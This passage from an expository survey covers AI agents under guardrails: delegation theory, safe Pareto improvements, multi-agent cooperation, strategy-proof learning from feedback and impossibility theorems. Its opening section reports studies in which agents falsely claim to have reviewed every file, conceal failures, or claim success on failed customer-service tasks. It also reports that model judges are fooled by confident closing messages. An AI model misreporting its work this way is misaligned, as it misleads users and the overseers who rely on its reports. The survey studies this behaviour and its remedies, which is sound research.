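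False reports are also common when nothing blocks the agent. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, asked 12 models to review sets of files small enough to read in full and state what they had covered. In 67.9% of 1,140 runs, the agent didn't open every file. In 80.4% of those incomplete reviews, it misled the user, either by claiming to have read everything or by not mentioning the gap. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed planted defects about 1.8 times as often as agents that had opened every file. A high rate of false reports among blocked agents therefore doesn't show that the block caused them.

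A habit learned in training fits these results best. Guo and colleagues suggest that training rewards models more for looking helpful and complete than for basing their answers on evidence. An agent trained this way would tend to claim success whether a guardrail had stopped it or it had stopped early on its own. The incentive to misreport would come from training, and the habit would persist even where lying gains the agent nothing. This is an inference, because none of these experiments compared models that differed only in whether their training rewarded admitting failure.

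### What makes the reports more honest

Asking an agent to be honest reduces misreporting, but giving it a set way to report failure reduces it more. When Guo and colleagues told three models not to guess and to report any problem, concealment rates fell from 64–83% to 25–50%. Zhu and colleagues compared a similar instruction with a form with separate fields for status, evidence, limitations and next step. The instruction reduced false claims of success from 22.8% to 9.3%, and the form reduced them to 0.8%. Sethi and colleagues required the model to begin each answer by marking the retrieval as "OK" or "FAILED", and dishonest answers fell from 14.1% to 0.87%.

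The last two experiments included only failures, so an agent that always reported failure would have scored as perfectly honest. Someone still needs to test how often these remedies make an agent report failure after a tool has worked.

Independent checks may also reduce false claims of success. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, examined 1,730 failed customer-service tasks. In the airline and retail tasks, where only the agent could change the records, it falsely claimed success in 45% to 48% of failures. In the telecom tasks, where the simulated customer could check the result, it did so in 3%. Only the telecom tasks had such a check, so the gap may have other causes.

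Having another language model read the conversation is a weaker safeguard. Advani's model judges tended to treat a confident closing message as evidence of success, but removing that message didn't solve the problem. If a firm could send a tenth of all conversations to a human reviewer, the best judge, which didn't see the closing message, would pick out only 13% of the false successes, while a simple classifier based on word patterns would pick out 72%.

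Whoever limits an agent can also tell it why an action was blocked. In *LEANGUARD* (2026), a test of guardrails on five models, agents that received only a refusal met the missing requirement and completed the action in 5.5% of cases. When the guardrail gave the reason, such as that the agent first needed the user's confirmation, this rose to 9.1%, and the number of blocked attempts fell from 983 to 719. Overall task success rose only from 68.9% to 70.9%, a difference that could be due to chance. A much larger share of agents recovered in Abdullah X's experiment (44 out of 51), but those agents usually had another permitted route to the same goal.

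## Limits when several agents interact

Dube calculates κ and W for one principal at a time and assumes that every other agent acts as it would after an honest report. A limit that causes each principal no loss by this measure can still leave all of them worse off if it applies to several agents at once.

Dube shows this with a stag hunt, a standard game about cooperation. Two agents each choose whether to hunt a stag or a hare. Catching a stag takes both of them, but either can catch a hare alone. In each cell, the first number is principal 1's payoff and the second is principal 2's.

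| | Agent 2 hunts stag | Agent 2 hunts hare |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 hunts stag | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| Agent 1 hunts hare | 3, 0 | 3, 3 |

Hunting stag is better than hunting hare only if the other agent hunts stag more than three quarters of the time. Dube assumes that agents with honest principals hunt stag no more often than that, so hare is each principal's best action when the other principal is honest.

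Suppose a provider replaces every choice of stag with hare. Each principal's best action is still available, so κ is zero. Every report leads to hare, so nobody gains by lying and W is also zero. By Dube's definition, the limit isn't binding. But the original game had two equilibria. In one, both agents hunt stag, neither principal gains by switching, and the principals get 8 in total. The limit leaves only the other, in which both agents hunt hare and the principals get 6 in total.

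Two firms' agents might each have to choose between a shared data format, which helps only if both use it, and their own format. A rule against relying on another firm's agent leaves neither firm worse off while the other's agent works alone, but it prevents the best outcome for both, in which both agents use the shared format.

Forbidding the agents to hunt stag does harm only if they would otherwise have coordinated on hunting it. If each independently hunts stag half the time, one often hunts stag alone, and the total averages 5. Forbidding stag then raises the total to 6.

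### Removing an action that both agents would choose

In a prisoner's dilemma, removing an action can help both principals. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) uses these payoffs.

| | Agent 2 cooperates | Agent 2 defects |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 cooperates | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| Agent 1 defects | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

Defecting gets an agent's principal 1 more than cooperating, whatever the other agent does. Two loyal agents therefore defect, and their principals get 2 each. If a limit-setter forbids both agents to defect, the principals get 3 each. If it forbids only one, that agent's principal gets 1 and the other principal gets 4.

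κ is 1 for each principal when the other agent still defects, although both principals gain 1 when the limit applies to both agents. In the stag hunt, κ was 0 and each principal could lose 1. Adding up the principals' κ values can therefore give the wrong sign for the total effect. The total also leaves out effects on everyone else. If the principals are rival sellers and cooperating means keeping prices high, they gain because their customers pay more.

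Two principals can set this limit themselves if each can see the other's instructions and the instructions bind the agents. Each tells its agent to cooperate if the other principal has given the same instruction, and to defect otherwise. Neither gains by instructing its agent differently, because the other agent would then defect.

### Safe Pareto improvements

That agreement is easy to reach because both principals know what their agents would otherwise do. Many games have several equilibria, so principals may disagree about what would happen by default, and so about whether a deal improves on it. Oesterheld and Conitzer look for instructions that leave no principal worse off, no matter how the agents would have played the original game. They call the result a *safe Pareto improvement*. In economics, a Pareto improvement is a change that benefits someone and harms nobody.

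In their main example, two countries want the same oil-rich desert. Each appoints an agent to decide whether to demand the desert and whether to send an army. If only one country sends an army, it gets 5 and the other gets −5. The other payoffs are as follows.

| | Both send armies | Neither sends an army |
|---|---|---|
| Both demand the desert | −3, −3 | 1, 1 |
| Only country 1 demands it | 2, 0 | 2, 0 |
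| Only country 2 demands it | 0, 2 | 0, 2 |
| Neither demands it | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

Each country does better by sending an army, whatever the other does, so both agents send one. If both also demand the desert, there is a war.

The countries can avoid this by forbidding their agents to send armies and telling them to treat the result as worth −3 to each country if both demand the desert. The agents then face the same choice between demanding and refraining, with the same stated payoffs, as they did with armies, so they should make the same decisions. The only difference is that if both demand the desert, each country actually gets 1 instead of −3.

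Both countries can see that this is an improvement without estimating the chance of war. If each agent would otherwise demand the desert a quarter of the time, as in the game's symmetric equilibrium, each country's expected payoff rises from 0.75 to 1.

Banning armies without the second instruction would not be safe. Each agent would then do better by demanding the desert, whatever the other did, so both would demand it and each country would get 1. A country that had expected to get 2 because the other would back down would refuse the ban.

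Each country must also make its instructions depend on whether the other gives matching instructions. Otherwise, one country could send an army against an unarmed opponent and get a payoff of 5. Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that suitable conditional instructions form an equilibrium if each principal's default payoff is at least what it could secure against an opponent trying to hurt it. A provider whose agents serve both sides could make such instructions unnecessary by imposing the limit on both.

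The argument relies on two assumptions about the agents:

- They never choose an action if another is better whatever the others do, and removing such inferior actions doesn't change how they play.
- Once nobody has such an action left, they play two games alike if the games differ only in the names of the actions and the scale of the payoffs.

Oesterheld and Conitzer acknowledge that the first assumption can fail if agents can make their own commitments, delegate further or play repeatedly. The second can fail if names or context make one outcome stand out. It may not hold for language models, since GPT-4o bid differently in Dube's auction when it had to choose from a menu.

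A principal can sometimes achieve a safe improvement by limiting only its own agent. In another of Oesterheld and Conitzer's examples, two robots share a resource that robot 1 can steal and robot 2 can guard. By default, robot 1 steals and robot 2 guards, which leaves both principals worse off than if neither did. Principal 1 can forbid theft and adjust robot 1's stated payoffs so that its choice between two projects looks the same as before. Robot 2 then has no reason to guard. The principals' payoffs rise from 2 and 4 to 3 and 5 if both robots work on the first project, and from 4 and 2 to 5 and 3 if both work on the second.

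Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, also let principals pay each other. The paper illustrates this with a version of the game of Chicken, in which each side can dare or swerve.

| | Original payoffs | Payoffs under the agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Both dare | −9, −9 | −2, −2 |
| Only player 1 dares | 5, 1 | 5, 3 |
| Only player 2 dares | 1, 5 | 3, 5 |
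| Both swerve | 3, 3 | 4, 4 |

Player 2 can also concede, which gives player 1 a payoff of 8 and player 2 nothing. Player 2 would never concede without being paid, because swerving always gives player 2 more, but no other outcome has as high a total payoff. Under the agreement, each player first chooses a "dare" or "swerve" token, and the two tokens determine what each player does and pays. For example, if player 1 chooses "dare" and player 2 chooses "swerve", player 2 concedes and receives 3 from player 1, which leaves player 1 with 5 and player 2 with 3.

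Every new payoff is half the old one plus 2.5, so the players have the same incentives to dare or swerve as before. The agreement keeps a penalty for when both players dare because removing it would make daring more attractive, and the players could no longer assume that they would choose as before.

A game often has several safe improvements, and the principals may disagree about which to use. In randomly generated games, Sauerberg and Oesterheld found that payments made safe improvements more common but tended to make bargaining over which one to use harder.

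### When a limit leaves the outcome unchanged

Dube proves that a limit has no effect on the equilibrium outcome if each principal has a reachable action that is best whatever the others do, and the limit keeps that action reachable. Neither of the first two games meets this condition, because in the stag hunt the best action depends on what the other agent does, and in the prisoner's dilemma the limit removes the best action.

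A second-price auction can meet this condition, because bidding one's true value is best against any rival bid. Suppose two users value an item at 200 and 120, and each user's agent bids whatever value the user reports. The softer guardrail again counts only 0.4 of each unit above 40, and users can enter any number on the form.

| | Reports | Bids | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| No guardrail | 200 and 120 | 200 and 120 | User 1 wins and pays 120 |
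| Guardrail, both users exaggerate | 440 and 240 | 200 and 120 | User 1 wins and pays 120 |
| Guardrail, both users are honest | 200 and 120 | 104 and 72 | User 1 wins and pays 72 |
| Guardrail, only user 2 exaggerates | 200 and 240 | 104 and 120 | User 2 wins and pays 104 |

The guardrail leaves the outcome unchanged only if both users exaggerate by the right amount. If both are honest, the seller loses 48. If only user 2 exaggerates, the item goes to the user who values it less, so honest users can lose out because of a rival's exaggeration as well as because of the guardrail.

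The result didn't apply to most of the clients in Dube's own second-price test, because the guardrail blocked their best bids. It also doesn't cover learning agents, whose users can gain by exaggerating even without a guardrail.

### Simplified messages and new equilibria

An auctioneer can also restrict the messages participants can send, for example by accepting only one bid from each participant instead of several. This can remove equilibria that relied on the banned messages, but it can also create new ones, because a participant who would have gained by sending a banned message may no longer have a reason to change what she does.

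*Simplified mechanisms with an application to sponsored-search auctions* (Milgrom, 2010) gives a condition, *outcome closure*, under which restricting participants' messages adds no equilibria. *Simplicity-Expressiveness Tradeoffs in Mechanism Design* (Dütting, Fischer and Parkes, 2011) states it in terms of payoffs. For every banned message, each participant must have a permitted one that is at least as good for her, as long as everyone else sends permitted messages.

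This is enough because if a restriction created a new equilibrium, someone in that equilibrium would gain by sending a banned message. Some permitted message would benefit her at least as much, so she would already have a reason to switch to it, which is impossible in an equilibrium.

Milgrom's own, stricter version requires that a permitted message can produce nearly the same outcome as the banned one. Perez-Richet proves in *A Note on the Tight Simplification of Mechanisms* that whenever this requirement isn't met, the restriction creates a new equilibrium for some set of preferences.

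Milgrom's main application is the sale of advertising positions next to search results. If advertisers can bid separately for each position, there is an equilibrium in which each bids high for a different position and nothing for the rest, so the search engine earns nothing. If each advertiser must make a single bid that counts for every position, anyone who wants a lower position has to bid something, and that bid sets the price of the position above. The restriction removes the equilibria with no revenue and adds no new ones. But as Dütting and colleagues point out, the argument relies on advertisers knowing how much the others value the positions.

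In the first two games, the harmful limit, removing stag, satisfies the payoff version of the condition because hare is the better choice when the other agent can hunt only hare. The helpful limit, removing defection, violates it because an agent would gain by defecting against one that must cooperate. The condition guarantees only that no outcome is worse than the worst equilibrium of the original game. Dütting and colleagues warn that it does not protect good equilibria.

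### Where the principals' losses come from

In *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games* (Sourbut, Hammond and Wood, 2024), each of several principals delegates every action to its own agent. Principals can lose from a failure of control, where an agent doesn't do what its principal wants, or a failure of cooperation, where the agents don't work well together. Sourbut and colleagues divide each problem into alignment and capability, and measure all four parts on a scale from 0 to 1.

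| Measure | What it captures |
|---|---|
| Individual alignment (IA) | How closely an agent's preferences match its principal's |
| Individual capability (IC) | How well an agent pursues its own preferences, given what the others do |
| Collective alignment (CA) | How closely the agents' preferences match one another |
| Collective capability (CC) | How far the agents get beyond the worst equilibrium towards the highest average payoff |

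In their example, two self-driving cars choose between a motorway and a coastal road. The motorway is worth 6 to each car and the coastal road 2. If both take the same route, congestion lowers the value to each car by 3 on the motorway or 2 on the coastal road. Suppose the passengers have the same preferences as their cars. The motorway is better for each car whatever the other does, so both take it and get 3 each. If they took different routes, they would get 6 and 2, an average of 4.

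The main theorem limits how far the principals' average payoff can fall below the highest possible average:

loss ≤ (4K/n) Σ mᵢ(1 − IAᵢ) + r[(w₀ − w_ε) + (1 − CC)(w* − w₀)] + R.

The first term covers differences between the agents' preferences and their principals'. In it, n is the number of principals, mᵢ is the strength of principal i's preferences, and K is a constant that depends on how one measures those differences. The second term covers the agents' mistakes and failures to cooperate. In it, w* is the agents' highest possible average payoff, w₀ is their average in the worst equilibrium, and w_ε is the worst average they could get given the size of their mistakes. The factor r converts agents' payoffs into principals' payoffs, and R corrects for differences between agents in that conversion and is zero if there are none.

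The cars are perfectly aligned with their passengers and make no mistakes, so only the cooperation part of the formula remains. With w* = 4, w₀ = 3 and a collective capability of 0, the upper bound on the loss is 1, which is exactly what the passengers lose.

Even the best average of 4 is below the 6 that each passenger would like. A second result links this gap to collective alignment. More capable cars can't close the gap, because they can't both have the motorway to themselves. But a limit can achieve the best average: if a road authority restricts the two cars to the motorway on alternate days, one car each day, each passenger gets an average of 4 instead of 3.

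Anyone who uses this formula to judge a limit should calculate w* without the limit. In the stag hunt, removing stag lowers the highest possible average from 4 to 3, so a calculation based on the restricted game would show no loss.

Sourbut and colleagues tested their results on randomly generated games. In games with about ten outcomes, they varied one measure at a time and held the others at 0.9. The principals' welfare rose with each measure, but alignment mattered more than capability, which they attribute to coordination being easy in small games. They also found alignment much easier than capability to estimate from observed play.

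### Tests with language models

Nobody appears to have applied these four measures to language-model agents, but several studies have measured how readily such agents cooperate. *Cooperative Profiles Predict Multi-Agent LLM Team Performance in AI for Science Workflows* (2026) compares how 41 models play six economic games with the equilibrium and with outcomes where no player could do better without another doing worse. *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker* (2026) put copies of the same model in groups where each copy could contribute up to 20 tokens. With no manager and no communication, they behaved as follows:

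| Model | Cooperation rate | Average contribution |
|---|---|---|
| Claude | 100% | 10.0 |
| GPT-4o | 99.7% | 9.95 |
| Gemini | 96% | 12.0 |
| DeepSeek | 64% | 8.44 |
| Grok | 16% | 1.52 |
| Qwen | 0% | 0 |

The same limit could therefore affect models very differently. A rule that every agent must contribute at least 10 tokens would change little in the Claude group but a great deal in the Qwen group.

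The results also matter for safe Pareto improvements, because Oesterheld and Conitzer's first assumption requires agents to avoid every action that looks inferior in a table of their own payoffs. In the usual form of these contribution games, an agent earns most in any single round by contributing nothing, whatever the others do. Models that contribute anyway may be acting to increase their payoffs in later rounds or the group's total. In either case, principals can't assume that these models will satisfy the assumption.

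*Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (2026) compares ways of giving language models a substitute goal, much like the instruction to treat a harmless clash as a war. The paper reports no known earlier experiments on safe Pareto improvements, with or without language models.

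## How the trade-off compares with known impossibility theorems

Dube groups the trilemma with older mechanism design theorems in which a designer can have any two of three properties but not all three. Whether it belongs with them depends partly on why those theorems hold.

### Delegation without payments

In the earlier example of the firm whose biased agent rents computing capacity, no permitted set reduces the firm's loss to zero. To see why, let a(θ) be the amount that follows when the agent reports the state θ honestly. An agent that wants θ + b and reports r gets

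−(a(r) − θ − b)².

Honesty is optimal only if this is highest at r = θ. Wherever the rule is smooth, its slope there must be zero, so

(a(θ) − θ − b) × a′(θ) = 0.

Either the amount doesn't respond to small changes in the state, or the agent gets exactly what it wants. The best cap combines the two, since the agent rents its ideal amount when that is below the cap and the capped amount otherwise. A rule can also jump between two amounts at a state where the agent likes them equally. *Communication in Settings with No Transfers* (Melumad and Shibano, 1991) shows that the principal's best rule jumps if the two sides disagree enough.

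The firm's ideal rule is a(θ) = θ. It rises with the state and always sets an amount that is b less than the agent wants, so it fails the condition unless b is zero. Every permitted set produces a rule that meets the condition, so unless b is zero, none gives the firm its ideal amount in every state.

Payments would solve the problem. If the firm charged the agent 2b per unit, and the agent weighed the charge against its loss from renting the wrong amount, it would rent exactly θ. Alonso and Matouschek rule out such payments. An AI agent would respond to a charge only if the charge were part of what it maximises.

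Randomizing the amount rented can replace a payment as an incentive for honesty, but it increases the firm's loss. Suppose b is 0.25 and, after a report of θ, the firm rents either nothing or θ + 0.5, with probabilities that make the average θ. If the report is 0.5, for example, it rents 0 or 1 with equal probability. A higher report would bring the agent a higher average but also more variation, and the two effects balance so that honesty is optimal. The firm then rents the right amount on average in every state, yet its expected loss is 0.25, four times the loss under full discretion. He and colleagues describe a more general constraint, that while the average amount is below what the agent wants, it can rise with the state only if the amounts also become more variable.

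Learning more about the conflict doesn't remove it. In *Designing Public Information for Strategic Advice*, Jain and Roy (2026) consider a bias that depends on something neither side knows yet, such as future demand. The principal can commission a public study of it, but the study cannot lower the bias on average. Suppose the bias averages 0.2 and a study would reveal whether it is 0.1 or 0.3. Ignoring any other use for the study, a principal who sets the best cap after each finding loses 0.0313 on average, compared with 0.0293 without the study. If the bias averages 0.4 and the study would reveal whether it is 0.3 or 0.5, the study reduces the average loss from 0.0747 to 0.0687. Jain and Roy conclude that a principal who can commit to a rule should reveal nothing unless the conflict may be large.

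### Voting and choosing from a menu

The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, which Novikov dates to 1973–1975, concerns rules that turn several people's rankings into a single outcome without using chance. A rule is *strategy-proof* if nobody can gain by misreporting, whatever the others report. If at least three outcomes are possible and people may rank them in any order, the only strategy-proof rule is dictatorship, in which one fixed person always gets her favourite.

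The reason is easiest to see with two people. Suppose Ann and Ben share a purchasing agent that must choose supplier X, Y or Z, and each supplier wins for some pair of reports. Once Ann has reported, Ben has a menu of suppliers he can still obtain. Honesty is optimal for him only if he always gets his favourite supplier on that menu. The menu must include Ann's favourite, because a strategy-proof rule must choose a supplier that both partners rank first if that supplier can win at all.

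Now suppose Ann ranks X first, Y second and Z third.

- Ben's menu can't consist of X and Z. If he ranked Y first and Z second, he would get Z, and Ann could get Y instead by claiming that Y was her favourite.
- It can't consist of X and Y either. Consider the menu that Ben would get if Ann reported X, Z, Y. If it lacks Y, she gains by making that report when Ben ranks Y first and X second, because he then gets X instead of Y. If it includes Y, it must also include Z, by the previous argument with the two suppliers exchanged. In that case, if Ann's true ranking were X, Z, Y and Ben ranked Z first and X second, she would gain by reporting X, Y, Z, because he would get X instead of Z.

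Ben's menu therefore contains either X alone, so that Ann decides, or all three suppliers, so that Ben decides. Which partner decides also cannot depend on Ann's ranking, because she would sometimes gain by reporting a false ranking that let her decide.

The theorem rules nothing out when there is only one person. A single user who gets the best item on a menu is a dictator in the theorem's sense, and she has no reason to lie however many items the menu has. In the two-person case, Ann's report determines Ben's menu, and Ben's choice then affects Ann, which gives her a reason to lie.

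People can share a rule without this difficulty if they don't care about one another's outcomes. Gan, Hu and Weng (2022), in *Optimal Contingent Delegation*, study a principal who decides one action for each of two agents, where each agent cares only about its own action. Any strategy-proof rule that doesn't use chance then amounts to giving each agent a permitted set that depends on the other's report. Thereze and Vaidya (2025) find a related result for a principal who deals with an agent through an informed delegate and can only restrict which menus of contracts the delegate may offer. These restrictions achieve exactly what a central mechanism could if it had to make honesty the agent's dominant strategy and never leave the agent worse off for taking part.

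The theorem also doesn't apply when there are only two possible outcomes. In a majority vote between suppliers X and Y, nobody gains by voting for the one she likes less. But the group then can't choose supplier Z, even if everyone prefers it. If Z is worth 1 to each of ten people and X and Y are each worth 0.01, the vote produces a total value of 0.1 instead of 10. A guardrail can cut a single user's options to any number without giving her a reason to lie, but a group with unrestricted preferences has to cut its list to two to get the same result.

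Another way to avoid an impossibility result is to restrict the preferences people may have. Suppose three people share an agent and want spending limits of 20, 50 and 90, and each prefers a limit closer to her own ideal. If the agent uses the median, 50, the third person gains nothing by claiming to want 200. If it used the average, that lie would raise the limit from 53 to 90, exactly what she wants.

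### The price of honesty in learning from feedback

Developers often train language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback, which uses people's comparisons of pairs of answers. These people, called labelers, may disagree about how the model should behave. In *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) ask what happens if labelers misreport their preferences to get the behavior they want.

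In one example, an answer is worth 0.5 to each of two labelers, and another is worth 0.75 to labeler 1 and nothing to labeler 2. A method that maximises total reported value picks the first answer, which has a total of 1. If labeler 1's feedback falsely implies that this answer is worth nothing to her, its reported total falls to 0.5 and the method picks the second answer. Labeler 1 gains 0.25 and labeler 2 loses 0.5. In the worst case, a single strategic labeler can make the result of an existing method almost arbitrarily bad.

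Requiring strategy-proofness also limits the total value a method can guarantee. Kleine Buening and colleagues translate each training problem into a vote. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem then implies that a strategy-proof method must either follow one fixed labeler or choose between two fixed options. They deduce that, with k labelers, no strategy-proof method can guarantee more than 1/k of the highest possible total value. Suppose there are ten labelers and the method follows one who values option A at 1 and option B at 0.99, while the other nine value A at 0 and B at 1. The method picks A, for a total of 1, although B would have produced 9.99.

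The bound is a worst case, not a measurement of any actual training run. Most labelers presumably disagree less than these ten do, and a developer may not need perfect strategy-proofness.

Kleine Buening and colleagues therefore propose a method that is only approximately strategy-proof. It estimates how much each labeler values each feature of an answer, takes the median for each feature, and chooses the model that does best under the most pessimistic estimates consistent with the data. If the model can vary each feature independently of the others, the most a labeler can gain by lying shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of comparisons she makes. A hundred times as many comparisons therefore reduce the limit to a tenth. Under the same assumption, total value approaches the best possible as the number of labelers grows, provided that n grows faster than the square of the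 number of labelers. The assumption may be unrealistic if, for instance, more detailed answers are also riskier.

### Trade between a buyer and a seller

Voting rules leave out money, but payments don't always make honesty compatible with the best outcome. In 1983, Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite studied a seller and a buyer who each know only their own valuation of an item. Suppose that the seller's cost and the buyer's value are independent and equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. One would like a procedure with four properties:

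- The item changes hands whenever it is worth more to the buyer than it costs the seller.
- Each side does best on average by being honest.
- Neither side expects to lose by taking part.
- Nobody else has to contribute money.

If trade took place whenever the buyer's value exceeded the seller's cost, the average gain would be 1/6. But a buyer can pose as one with a slightly lower value and get that buyer's terms. To keep her honest, her expected profit must rise with her value at a rate equal to her probability of trading. A buyer with value v meets a seller with a lower cost with probability v, so she must expect a profit of at least v²/2, which averages 1/6 over all buyers. By the same reasoning, the seller must also expect 1/6 on average. Keeping both honest therefore requires total profits of 1/3, twice what the trades create, and an outsider would have to pay the difference.

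The best procedure without a subsidy lets the two trade only if the buyer's value exceeds the seller's cost by at least 1/4. The necessary profits and the gains from trade are then both 9/64, or about 84% of 1/6. A fixed price of 1/2 yields a slightly lower average gain of 1/8, but it makes honesty optimal for each side whatever the other reports.

This limit applies even to loyal agents. If a buyer's AI agent bargains with a seller's, and neither can prove its principal's valuation, the theorem covers every procedure they could use. The limit does not apply if there is a subsidy, if participation is compulsory, or if everyone knows in advance that trade is worthwhile. For example, if the buyer's value is always above 1 and the seller's cost is always below 1, they can trade at a price of 1.

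### Auctioneers who might cheat

All the procedures so far assume that whoever runs them follows the rules. *Credible Auctions* (Akbarpour and Li, 2020) drops that assumption for an auctioneer who communicates privately with each bidder. The auctioneer can break the rules as long as each bidder sees only what honest play could have produced. An auction is *credible* if the auctioneer cannot profit from doing this.

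Akbarpour and Li study auctions that maximise the seller's revenue when only the winner pays and bidders' values are drawn independently from the same, suitably regular distribution. They consider three properties: credibility, strategy-proofness and a *static* format, in which each bidder makes one sealed bid. Each standard auction has two of the three.

| Auction | Static | Strategy-proof | Credible |
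|---|---|---|---|
| First-price | Yes | No | Yes |
| Second-price | Yes | Yes | No |
| Ascending (the price rises until one bidder is left) | No | Yes | Yes |

No auction of this kind can have all three properties. For honest bidding to be a bidder's best choice whatever the others do, the price she pays must depend on their bids. In a static auction, the auctioneer sees every bid before setting that price and can misstate the others' bids to her. For example, if two users bid 200 and 120 in a second-price auction, the auctioneer can charge the winner 199 by claiming that the other bid was 199, and the winner cannot tell that this is false. Akbarpour and Li quote an online advertising industry newsletter reporting that some auctioneers raise the minimum price after the bids arrive.

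In an ascending auction, the auctioneer doesn't know how much more the last bidder would pay. Suppose each bidder's value is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 300, the item is worth nothing to the seller, and bidding starts at the best minimum price, 150. If the second-to-last bidder drops out at 200, the auctioneer can sell for 200. A fake bid could raise the price to 210, but with probability 1/10 the last bidder would drop out, so the expected revenue would fall to 189.

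*Dynamic Threats to Credible Auctions* (2025) proves a harsher result in a different setting. When the best minimum price depends on the seller's own cost, no static auction that is best for the seller is credible, not even a first-price auction. The seller could, for instance, look at one bid before telling the next bidder the minimum price.

Public communication can avoid the impossibility, because the auctioneer couldn't misstate bids if all bidders announced them openly and at the same time. In a deferred-revelation auction, bidders submit locked bids and open them later. According to *Credibility Trilemma in Polymatroidal Service Markets* (2026), Ferreira and Weinberg showed that such an auction can be credible, strategy-proof and best for the seller if it runs on a secure blockchain that nobody can censor and the distribution of values meets a stricter condition. Chitra and colleagues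 later showed that any public broadcast channel could replace the blockchain.

### Does Dube's trilemma belong to the family?

Dube calls Akbarpour and Li's theorem the nearest relative of the trilemma. The two results have the same form, but Dube assumes that the platform follows its published rules, while Akbarpour and Li consider an auctioneer who may break the rules.

The resemblance is weaker when no other people are involved. Dictatorship is harmless when there is only one voter. With one bidder, the seller's best auction is a fixed price, which is static, strategy-proof and credible. If everyone knows the seller's cost, a price equal to that cost produces every worthwhile trade. The delegation result needs an agent whose aims differ from the principal's. Dube's trilemma still holds under all of these changes, so it applies to a single user with a loyal agent even if nobody else has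 any interest in what she does.

The trade-off still holds because a guardrail is binding if and only if it lacks at least one of the other two properties, truthfulness and capability preservation. The proof showed that a guardrail with both properties can't be binding. Conversely, if a guardrail isn't binding, an honest report gets the user her best action, so the guardrail must be both truthful and capability-preserving.

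Akbarpour and Li's properties are not tied together in this way. In a Dutch auction, for example, the price falls until somebody accepts it. This auction isn't static, and it isn't strategy-proof either, because the best moment to accept depends on what the other bidders are likely to do. The definitions of the three auction properties don't by themselves make them incompatible. Proving that they are incompatible requires an argument about what the auctioneer knows when setting the price.

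The delegation result is a better guide to the conflict between a user and a provider. In the earlier first-price auction, a user with value v who bids x gets

v²/1200 − (x − v/2)²/300,

so she loses in proportion to the square of her distance from v/2. This has the same form as the payoff in the delegation model. The user now takes the place of the biased agent, and a provider that wants lower bids takes the place of the firm. Wherever the bid varies smoothly with her value, a guardrail can therefore keep her honest only by giving her v/2 or a constant bid. The hard cap of 40 does this. The softer guardrail turns an honest report above 80 into a bid of 24 + 0.2v, which is neither constant nor her ideal bid, so she must have a reason to lie.

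In this auction, the older condition is more informative than the trilemma because it identifies which bidding rules keep users honest. It also explains why the provider can't get the bids it wants, which would respond to users' values but stay below what the users want. However, the trilemma applies to any payoffs, and the equation for κ + W gives the amount an honest user loses under a particular guardrail without a model of what the provider wants.

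The trilemma resembles the known impossibility theorems in form, as Dube claims, but it doesn't reveal a new conflict between people or a difficulty as deep as those in voting and trade. Dube also says that the trilemma adds truthfulness to a trade-off that earlier work had treated as two-sided, and lists the study of human feedback as an example. But strategy-proofness is a form of truthfulness, so that study had already quantified the loss from requiring it.

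| Result | What cannot hold together | Main assumptions | Ways out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delegation | An honest report from the agent and the principal's ideal action in every state | Constant bias that is not zero, quadratic losses, no payments, no use of chance | Payments, proof of the state, an unbiased agent |
| Gibbard–Satterthwaite | Strategy-proofness, at least three possible outcomes and no dictator | Any ranking is possible, no payments, no use of chance | Two outcomes, or preferences that suit a median rule |
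| Strategy-proof learning from feedback | Strategy-proofness and a guarantee of more than 1/k of the best total value | k labelers who may disagree completely, no payments | Approximate strategy-proofness with a median rule, if the model can vary each feature independently |
| Myerson–Satterthwaite | Every worthwhile trade, honesty, voluntary participation and no subsidy | Both valuations are private and independent, and trade may or may not be worthwhile | A subsidy, compulsory participation, or trade that is certain to be worthwhile |
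| Credible auctions | A static format, strategy-proofness and credibility | The auction is best for the seller, communication is private, values are independent and similarly distributed, only the winner pays | Public bids, deferred revelation, or giving up one property |
| Dube's trilemma | A binding guardrail, honest reports and access to the best action | One best action, no new actions, no cost of lying | A substitute that is just as good, a new action, or a cost of lying |
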